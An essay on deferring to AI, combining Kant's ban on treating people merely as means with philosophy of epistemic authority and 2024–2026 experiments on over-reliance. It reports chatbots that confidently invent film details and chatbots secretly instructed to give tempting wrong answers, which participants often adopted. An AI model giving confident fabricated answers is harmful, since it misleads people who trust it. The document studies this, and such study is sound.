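# Deferring to AI: human judgement, over-reliance and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means

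## The question and the Kantian ideas behind it

To defer to an AI system is to accept its verdict because the system gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. People now take exam questions, moral dilemmas and legal arguments to chatbots, and courts and welfare offices use software when they decide about bail and benefits. This raises two questions. The first is whether the habit weakens human judgement, meaning the ability to weigh a particular case and reach one's own verdict, including the verdict that one does not know. The second is whether it wrongs anybody. Philosophers who ask the second question often apply the rule of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) that nobody may ever treat a person merely as a means.

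A hearing in East St Louis, Illinois, in November 2026 was an unusually pure case of deference to AI. The plaintiff's lawyer in an employment dispute answered nearly all of federal judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions by reading AI answers off his phone. She told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on. According to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, her order of 30 November found "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the answers were accurate, let alone whether the arguments helped his client. She wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it" to address the court, rather than using it to search the record faster. She then barred lawyers, and people representing themselves, from using AI to present arguments or at trial. As the newspaper reports it, she objected to the lawyer reading out answers instead of using his own judgement,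 whether or not any particular answer was wrong.

The general worry behind such cases comes down to four claims:

1. People follow AI advice when they should not, because the advice is wrong or because they ought to have judged for themselves (over-reliance).
2. Following it in this way weakens their judgement, so that they judge worse, or less willingly, once the AI is gone (erosion).
3. A person who lets their own judgement weaken wrongs themselves (the wrong to oneself).
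4. Those who build or use such systems treat other people merely as means (mere use).

These claims are easy to confuse, but each could be true while the others were false. Someone might follow an AI's bad advice every day for a year and still judge as well as ever without it. Someone else might lose the skill of judging because their assistant never makes a mistake, so nothing prompts them to think. A more accurate system would therefore reduce the number of wrong answers people accept, but would not by itself keep them in practice at judging.

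Relying on AI could also erode someone's judgement without wronging anybody. Suppose a woman lets an app choose every restaurant for her, and after some years she can no longer tell from a menu whether she will like the food. Most people would call this small loss of judgement a pity at worst. Calling it a wrong requires the moral premise that people owe it to themselves to maintain their judgement, or at least the kinds that matter. Experiments can't establish that premise, and finding that judgement survives heavy use of AI wouldn't refute it, because the premise is about what would be wrong if judgement did weaken.

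The claim about mere use hardly belongs to the same chain. If a company lied to the workers who labelled its chatbot's training data about what the work was for, it would have wronged them even if every user stayed as sharp as before. A company could also deal honestly with everyone whose labour and writing it drew on, and still sell a product that left its customers unable to think through a hard decision.

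### Three groups of people

Three of the four claims, over-reliance, erosion and the wrong to oneself, are about people who defer to AI, such as the lawyer with the phone. The fourth, mere use, is mostly about other people, who fall into two groups.

Some are decision subjects, the people a decision is about, such as a defendant, a patient or a benefit claimant. The lawyer's client was one, since the court was ruling on the client's case. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, discuss loan applicants and students whose grades depend on an algorithm. They object that the usual statistical measures of fairness add up benefits across a population, whereas Kant's rule protects each person individually.

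The rest are people whom companies use to build or run the systems. They include workers who label data, writers whose texts were used to train a model, and users when a company learns from their conversations. It is disputed whether using someone's data counts as using the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* leaves the question open, and points out that if it does count, a ban on using people merely as means would apply to the ordinary practices of technology companies.

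One person can be in all three positions. A nurse may follow a triage tool at work, have a program score her mortgage application, and have written old forum posts that helped train a language model. Her moral position differs each time. She can stop deferring to the triage tool, at least if her employer lets her. She may have no way to decline the mortgage score, and she may not know that her posts were used.

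### The Formula of Humanity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant sought the supreme principle of morality. He called it the categorical imperative because it binds people whatever they happen to want, whereas advice such as "exercise if you want to be fit" binds only those who want to be fit. He gave the principle several wordings, which he took to be formulas of a single law. One of them, which scholars call the Formula of Humanity, requires each of us to treat humanity, "as much in your own person as in the person of every other ..." (4:429, meaning volume 4, page 429 of the standard German edition).

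The sentence applies to oneself and to others, and it makes one negative and one positive demand. Kant's four examples cover the combinations. A man who kills himself to escape a burdensome condition uses himself merely as a means to a bearable life up to its end. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep uses the lender merely as a means. The other two are a man in comfortable circumstances who neglects his talents and a prosperous man who refuses to help people in hardship. Kant does not say that these two use anyone. Their conduct is compatible with preserving humanity but does nothing to further it, which he thinks the rule also requires.

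Kant's man who lets his talents rust is the obvious model for someone who lets their judgement weaken. Kant counts developing one's talents as a wide or "meritorious" duty, unlike the strict duties that suicide and the lying promise violate. If deferring to a machine is like letting a talent rust, the person who defers fails to treat their own humanity fully as an end, which is a lesser charge than using themselves merely as a means. Kant is sterner about people who let others think for them in his essay on enlightenment. He also believed that people can treat themselves merely as a means, and listed lying to others as one way of doing so, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see how the idea is supposed to work in such cases.

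Most of the difficulty lies in the word "merely". People often use one another without doing wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, waiters use customers to get tips, and customers use waiters to get dinner. Professors try out ideas on students, who use professors to become expert. So showing that a company uses its customers or data workers doesn't show that it wrongs them. The lying promise is wrong because the lender, in Kant's words, "cannot possibly be in harmony" with the way the borrower is treating him. The borrower gets the money only by hiding the fact that would have made the lender refuse. Later philosophers have drawn several competing tests from this passage, some based on whether the other person could share the user's purpose and others on consent.

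The rule is absolute. A surgeon who takes an unwilling donor's organs to save five patients breaks it, however good the overall result. Someone who accepts the rule therefore cannot excuse using people merely as means by pointing to an AI system's benefits to everyone else. The rule is also wider than its best-known phrase, because a person can wrong another without using them at all, for example by showing contempt. If an office turns a claimant away because of a bad score, perhaps nobody has used them as a means. Their complaint might have to be that nobody treated them as an end.

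The rule also binds only beings who can follow it. In *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, Hanna and Kazim (2021) build on Kant without claiming to interpret him. They describe computers as tools that persons make for human purposes, and hold only persons responsible for the results. On this reading, the accusation of treating someone merely as a means applies to people who design, sell or deploy AI systems and to their employers, not to the software.

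### Humanity, price and dignity

"Humanity" here refers to a rational capacity, not to the species or to kindness. A translator's note to the Groundwork explains that Kant distinguishes three predispositions in us. Animality gives us instincts for survival, procreation and company. Humanity is the capacity to set ends by reason, find means to them, and organise them into a whole, which Kant calls happiness. Personality is the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and answer for following them. The Formula therefore protects, roughly, a person's power to decide what to pursue and to pursue it by reason. Someone who decides badly still has this power, so a person whose judgement was eroded would not count for less.

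A few pages later, at 4:434–435, Kant says what this power is worth. Everything, he writes, has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if it is above all price and "admits of no equivalent". Skill and industry in labour have a market price. Wit, lively imagination and moods have what he calls an affective price, because they please our taste. Keeping promises and being benevolent on principle have an inner worth. Dignity belongs to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality.

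This distinction bears directly on deference, and it can support either side. If judgement is a skill, it has a market price on Kant's own account, and a machine that does the job as well is a fair replacement for it. Few people think that a navigator wrongs herself by trusting a satellite fix. But if judgement is part of how a person sets ends and acts on principle, nothing can replace it, not even a correct verdict from elsewhere. Much of the disagreement over AI and judgement is about which description fits a given decision. Choosing a restaurant seems to fit the first and deciding whether to report a friend's crime the second, but many decisions fall in between.

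Kantians also disagree about what dignity is. Hanna and Kazim treat it as an infinite value, using the mathematician Georg Cantor's ranking of infinities to say that a person's worth lies in a higher category than any economic good. They still allow addition across persons, so that saving two people is twice as good as saving one. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status and that talk of value is misleading here. To have this status is to be among those for whom the principles people act on must be able to hold universally. The difference matters when someone defends a system that slights one person to protect many. Bader's account has no totals to compare, whereas anyone who accepts Hanna and Kazim's arithmetic can at least ask which total is greater, although Hanna and Kazim themselves hold the ban on mere use to be absolute.

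### Judgement as a talent

Kant's remarks on judgement come from a different book, the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he defines it as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). A lawyer may know that an employer must give reasonable notice, but she needs judgement to tell whether nine days was reasonable for this employee after that conversation with the manager.

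A further rule could not replace her judgement. She might look up a rule for deciding what counts as reasonable, but she would then have to judge whether it fits the nine days, and a rule for settling that would itself need applying. The Kant scholar Allison (2001), in *Kant's Theory of Taste*, sets out the argument that rules for applying rules lead to an infinite regress, so at some point a person must simply see that the case is an instance of the rule. This is why Kant calls judgement a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught" (A133/B172, the page numbers of the first and second editions). His later *Critique of Judgment* distinguishes placing a case under a given rule from the harder task of finding the rule when only the case is given.

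In *The Art of Judgment*, Makkai (2021) argues that readings like Allison's, on which the regress ends in an immediate act of seeing, miss the point. She takes Kant's lesson to be that someone must actually do the judging, and that no rule, however detailed, can replace this. She also thinks Kant was aware that people may want to avoid judging, because how they judge reveals something of who they are. She is not writing about AI, but a person who takes a verdict from an AI avoids revealing themselves in this way, which may be part of the appeal.

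On either reading, a chatbot cannot hand over judgement along with its answers. It can supply rules, considerations and worked reasons, but the reader must still judge whether they fit the case. We can learn less from Kant's remark about what happens when people stop practising. Judgement might fade, as a foreign language does, or it might last. The argument about rules doesn't settle which, so researchers would have to test how people judge once the AI is taken away.

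## Reliance, deference and over-reliance: when is it reasonable to follow a machine?

"Trusting AI" can refer to several things that can occur separately. Suppose a family doctor photographs a patient's mole, and an image-reading program classes it as benign. If she considers this alongside the mole's shape and the patient's family history and makes up her own mind, she is taking advice. If she believes the mole is benign simply because the program classed it so, she is deferring. Reliance concerns what she does, whatever she believes. She relies on the program if she sends the patient home because of its output, even if she privately doubts it and is only following clinic policy. She delegates if she hands over the decision itself, for instance by letting the program close benign cases that she never sees.

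A clinician over-relies on an AI if she accepts its verdict of "benign" when the mole is malignant. She also over-relies if the verdict is correct but she lets it settle a question that was hers to judge, perhaps whether to remove a harmless mole for the patient's peace of mind.

An observer can see reliance but not deference. If a program rates a mole harmless and the doctor sends the patient home, she may have deferred to the program, or she may have looked at the mole and agreed. Experiments on AI advice mostly record behaviour, so they measure reliance, and deference has to be inferred.

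### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)*

A woman guesses that a flat will sell for £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £300,000 and settles on £270,000. She has moved £70,000 of the £100,000 between her guess and the estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.7. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first guess, and it does not reflect whether the advice was good.

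For yes/no questions with known answers, researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted people as over-reliant whenever their final answer matched wrong advice, even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. Most of the others looked only at cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagreed, and measured how often people who were wrong switched to right advice and how often people who were right kept their answer.

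The stricter method requires participants to give their own answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. But people who open a chatbot often have not yet formed an answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a person answers yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent, meaning the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. Both are right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of questions and both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%, so they disagree on the remaining 36%. Only the AI is right on 25.5% of questions, and only the person is right on 10.5%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 71% of the time (25.5 / 36).

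If the person always defers, she gets 85%. If she could always tell which of the two was right, she would get 95.5%, failing only where both were wrong. Nobody can do that without already knowing the answers, but she may know which subjects she is strong in. Suppose she can recognise that a fifth of the questions fall in those subjects, and she gets 98% of them right and 63% of the rest, so her average is still 70%. Her best policy is to trust herself on that fifth and the AI on everything else.

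| Policy | Right answers | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Always defer | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Trust herself only on her strong subjects | 87.6% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Always pick whichever is right | 95.5% | 30% | 0% |

The person who trusts herself over the AI only on her strong subjects does as well as anyone with her knowledge could, yet she accepts four out of five of the AI's errors. A researcher who looked only at how often she accepts errors would call her badly over-reliant. By the same measure, someone who ignored the AI altogether would look far more careful, despite getting many more questions wrong. A high over-reliance score therefore doesn't prove poor judgement.

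The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on the formula. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of times people give up a correct first answer for wrong advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements. By that formula, the person who always defers has a rate of 10.5 / 36, or 29%, compared with 100% when over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong advice accepted.

It is generous to assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, since the same trick question may fool both. The more their errors overlap, the less she can gain by choosing between their answers. If she gets wrong every question that the AI gets wrong, overruling it never helps. For the same reason, asking a second AI may add less than it seems to. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together gave about as much information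 as two independent votes.

The example also treats every mistake as equally bad. A missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, so a doctor might reasonably overrule a machine's "benign" more readily than its "suspicious". And because the example counts only right answers, it has no bearing on whether the person should have judged for herself.

### Does an expert's verdict replace one's own reasons?

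Philosophers discussed this arithmetic before anyone applied it to AI. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who knows that, in a certain range of cases, she errs more often than some authority does. Suppose she makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. Where she ends up agreeing with the authority, her error rate falls to its level, but where she still disagrees, she errs at her old, higher rate. Raz concluded that she can match the authority only by letting its judgement "pre-empt" her own.

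*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) applies the idea to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons, instead of being weighed with them. A person counts as an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. I can still be aware of the reasons I set aside, just as a driver who stops at a red light knows that she is in a hurry but doesn't treat that as a reason to keep going. Since I decide whom to trust, Zagzebski regards belief on authority as part of governing oneself.

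She also cites experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green, and it flashes green 75% of the time. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People pick green on about three-quarters of the trials and red on the rest, so on average they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that we should treat experts as advisers whose word is one more piece of evidence, as jurors should treat expert witnesses. Suppose that a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, she can rationally believe him against everything she has seen. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can destroy one's belief that the speaker is an authority, so a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour should stop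 trusting the doctor. Lackey answers that a claim looks outrageous only against the rest of what we know, so the patient must have been weighing the doctor's words all along.

Lackey adds that pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. It also leaves people without evidence of their own if they lose faith in an authority, because they had no need to gather any while they trusted it.

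Lackey also disputes the arithmetic, because following the authority except when you know it is wrong would beat always following it. The person who trusts herself on her strong subjects does much the same, and gains 2.6 points over constant deference. But the gain depends on how well she knows her own strengths. If she felt just as sure about that fifth of the questions but got only 75% of them right, trusting herself there would lower her score to 83%, below what she would get by always deferring. Raz's argument assumes that she has no other relevant information, while Lackey's exception assumes that she has some and can tell when it is good. Which of them is right for a particular person therefore depends partly on facts about her, such as whether she is overconfident.

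### When the expert is an opaque machine

An opaque AI gives verdicts without reasons that the user can check. On Zagzebski's test, the user can still reasonably defer to it if she conscientiously judges that it does better than she would on this kind of question. According to a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority*, even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in the relevant sense. The user's judgement is not easy to reach, because she learns little about a chatbot's reliability on tax law by checking its answers on geography, and it may write just as confidently about both.

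The advisers Lackey describes explain themselves, answer questions and listen, and a layperson can assess those qualities even when she can't tell which expert is right. An opaque classifier does none of this, so its user can weigh only its reliability. If it is much more reliable than she is, weighing its verdict against her own judgement will nearly always lead her to accept it, just as pre-emption would. Chatbots explain patiently and clearly whether or not they are right, so the qualities Lackey looks for are a weaker guide in a chatbot than in a human consultant.

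The two views explain differently why a user may sometimes rely on her own knowledge when the machine may lack it. Suppose a satnav directs a driver onto a road that she can see is flooded. A defender of pre-emption can say that the satnav has no authority over this stretch of road because of the flood. On Lackey's view, she was right to keep counting her own evidence, and she could not have noticed the flood without watching the road.

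Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that opacity makes the old objections to pre-emption worse. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their own reasons into account, and it shows none of the hesitation that might warn them otherwise. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has nothing to put in its place. Lange's alternative is to defer to a proven system by default, but to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

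- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a version of the view that the machine's output is one reason among others, but in practice it looks more like deference with exceptions. A Razian could accept most of it. He expects that watching for the exceptions will maintain professionals' skills, but only evidence could confirm this prediction. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard, though some narrowly focused medical imaging tools come close.

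*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate it is. This may not matter much to someone who only wants the right answer, since a thermometer is also useful without having expertise.

### Do people know when to overrule the machine?

Lackey's and Lange's exceptions help only people who can tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination fell short of AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger partner, but beat people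 alone by 0.46 when they were stronger.

One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns. When participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. When they classified photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. If the people's errors were independent of the AI's, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 95% on the birds, so the participants chose well.

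People judging the hotel reviews relied on the AI too little on balance, and would have scored higher by accepting all its verdicts. Each review was either fake or genuine, so a score four points below the AI's means that, in every hundred reviews, they rejected correct advice four more times than they rejected wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the pool. Results varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to how any single tool will perform.

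More capable systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, but this still needs testing because those studies may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

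A lack of feedback may help explain the results of many of these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment gave people about 30 questions in a single session, with no practice, and never told them whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (g = 0.12), and worse when they did not (g = −0.17), though neither effect was clearly different from zero.

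The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its advice. Explanations were associated with clear losses when people got no feedback (−0.31) and with probable gains when they did (0.30). No experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies might explain this. Still, the result fits Raz's argument, which starts with a person who can identify the cases in which the authority judges better than she does. That is hard to do if she never learns whether her answers were right.

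### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known studies seem to conflict on whether people favour advice from algorithms or from humans. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants had not seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference. In the same study, professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

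Later research has paid more attention to who takes the advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, conclude from earlier studies that experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices tend to follow even poor advice. How expert people feel they are seems to matter most. In the paper's experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI that always gave sound advice. They never learned whether their decisions were good.

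Participants who felt they were experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on. They accepted more when the AI withheld advice on a random subset of decisions, apparently because checking every recommendation had worn them out. Participants who felt unsure tended to accept less advice from this selective AI. A company that redesigned a tool to reduce one group's under-reliance could therefore make the other group's worse.

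### A case where deferring looks sensible

Forecasting contests come close to Raz's conditions, since each question eventually gets an answer and the organisers can score every forecaster. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Suppose someone with no special knowledge wants to know how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates by spring. She would be sensible to take such a system's figure over her own hunch, even if she cannot follow how the system reached it.

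Winning a single contest takes some luck, so a comparison of whole teams is firmer evidence. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points a year earlier. A professional who deferred to the bots in 2025 would have lost a large advantage, but one who ignores them now misses a second opinion about as good as her colleagues'. She may do best to weigh the bots' forecasts against her own, as Lackey recommends, while an amateur may do best to defer.

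Forecasts are unusually easy to check because the event either happens or it doesn't. If a person asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's crime, no later event will show whether the answer was right, so they have no comparable track record by which to judge the chatbot's advice.

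## Do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

To test whether people follow bad advice, researchers need questions with known answers and an AI that gets them wrong. Two teams reported large experiments of this kind in 2026. The first picked questions that its AI could not answer and measured how often people still admitted they did not know. The second secretly instructed a chatbot to give wrong answers and measured how often people adopted them.

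### Who still answers "I don't know"?

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put six questions about small visual details in films to 3,132 people across five studies, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* and what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. Hardly any text online mentions these details, so a language model trained mostly on text tends to invent an answer. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer by leaving the box empty or writing that they did not know. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

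In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the AI before answering. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, while people without AI declined 36%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recorded answers from the same model instead. In that study, participants with AI declined 3% of the questions and those without it declined 44%.

Studies 2 to 4 added payments for some participants, who earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were. That question may have encouraged guessing, so Study 3 dropped it and reminded people of the payment rule every time. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

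| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Where no money was at stake, it cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so people must have dropped some answers they would otherwise have got right. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, which looks much like copying. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 6%, because one of its eighteen recorded answers, that the turtle is green, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another was half right, and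 someone who copied only the right half of that answer, and all the others in full, would have scored 11%.

Participants with AI were also far more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average confidence of unpaid participants in Study 2 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If the scale is roughly a percentage chance of being right, people without AI judged their accuracy well, since they got 28% right, but people with AI greatly overestimated theirs, since they got only 10% right.

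### What the bad advice cost

The payment rule in Study 2 makes it possible to calculate how the advice affected participants' earnings. Average earnings per question equal the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, multiplied by ten cents. The result depends on whether the paper reports correct answers as a share of all six questions or only of those a person answered. It appears to use all six, because the analysis covers all 812 participants, and anyone who declined every question would otherwise have no score.

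On that basis, paid participants without AI got 33.4% of questions right, declined to answer 21.1% and got 45.5% wrong, losing an average of 1.2 cents per question. Those with AI got 17.3% right, declined 1.8% and got 80.9% wrong, losing 6.4 cents. On the other reading, the losses would be about 2.6 and 6.4 cents, so participants with AI lost more than twice as much either way.

Both groups would have done better to decline every question, which loses nothing under this rule. Answering helps only when one is more likely to be right than wrong. People without AI were right on 42% of the questions they chose to answer, so they guessed slightly too freely, while people with AI were right on 18%.

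However, the people with AI were not reckless, given what they believed. Their average confidence was 73.5, and anyone with a 73.5% chance of being right should answer, since the expected gain is 4.7 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open why people said "I don't know" less often, but suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence figures also allow a simpler explanation, that people keep the same threshold and the AI convinces them they have passed it. Comparing equally confident people with and without AI could distinguish the two explanations.

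Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what a person can know beforehand. The researchers argue that following the advice was not sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But when they put the same questions to leading chatbots in July 2026, the chatbots all got the question about Monica's car wrong but often got the others right. Someone used to such assistants could reasonably expect a good answer to a film question, and nothing on the screen suggested that this AI was worse. It is harder to excuse participants who gave up correct answers. A person who remembers the red and white kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* has evidence that an AI describing it as yellow is mistaken.

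### The prediction that failed

Before collecting the data for Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that money would make people decline to answer questions more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect because the pull of a ready answer would outweigh the incentive. The predicted weakening did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, money raised the share of questions declined by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it, but this 3-point difference was well within chance. In Study 2, money had no clear effect on declining in either group.

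Percentage points may also understate how people with AI responded to money, because their rate of declining started so close to zero. In Study 3, money raised that rate more than fourfold, from 1.7% to 7.8%, while the rate for people without AI rose by little more than a quarter. People with AI and money at stake still declined far less often than people with no AI and no money at stake.

Money mainly changed how people treated the AI. In Study 3, they consulted it on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. In Study 4, they could not avoid seeing the advice, so the improvement from 7% to 14% probably came from rejecting it. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. That is a fair reading of a single session, which was too short for anyone to lose a skill.

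### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator.

Their three studies, with 1,372 people in all, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, inside the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short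 justification.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, some with a chatbot and some without. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

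When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time in Study 1 and 73.2% of the time across all the studies. These rates leave out the puzzles on which people didn't consult the faulty chatbot, about half of the total. Out of every hundred puzzles with a faulty chatbot in Study 1, people consulted it on 53 and adopted its wrong answer on 42.

Many of those 42 mistakes would have happened anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people even without a chatbot. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better estimate of the harm. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with a faulty chatbot than without one, so the chatbot caused a net loss of about one correct answer in every seven puzzles.

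"Surrender" is also a strong word for what the researchers observed. They classed people as surrendering if they consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer and adopted it, and as offloading if they rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. Someone who read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing would count as surrendering. Some of the pooled results do point to deference, however. People who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to. We would expect this pattern if people often followed the chatbot without thinking the puzzle through.

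### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered scores with and without AI. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, compared with 34% for people who hardly used it, but only 12% when it was wrong. So people in a hurry have the most to gain from good advice but very little protection against bad advice.

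Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would reduce over-reliance. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% in the comparison group, but still adopted most of them. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

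The improvement looks smaller when compared with how the same people did alone. Each participant answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64% of those with money and feedback got it right, against 42% of the rest. With a faulty chatbot, the two groups scored 46% and 31%. The wrong advice therefore lowered the motivated group's score by about 19 percentage points and the other group's by about 12. Money and feedback made people better at the puzzles but, on this measure, no less vulnerable to the chatbot's mistakes. One puzzle per person is a rough baseline, so the difference between 19 and 12 could be due to chance.

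Because Shaw and Nave introduced money and feedback together, their experiment can't show which one helped. In the film studies, where people earned money but got no feedback, correct answers with AI rose by only 5 to 7 points, compared with 15 points on Shaw and Nave's puzzles with a faulty chatbot. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the gap suggests that feedback may explain much of the improvement.

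### How much do engineered errors prove?

Both teams made their AI far less reliable than the tools that most people use. That was necessary to separate following advice from being right, but it means that neither experiment shows how much harm people suffer from following AI in ordinary life. Shaw and Nave's own figures suggest that access to AI would often help. If a chatbot is right with probability *r*, and people treat it as they did in Study 1, their expected score is:

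*71.0% × r + 31.5% × (1 − r)*

The expected score exceeds the unaided 45.8% whenever *r*, the chatbot's accuracy, is above about 36%. Even the chatbot in the experiment, which was wrong half the time, raised the average score by about five points. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would score 67%, but they could score 90% by copying every answer. So participants who followed four-fifths of the wrong answers they received would be relying too little on a chatbot that accurate. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, which is doubtful if they get feedback.

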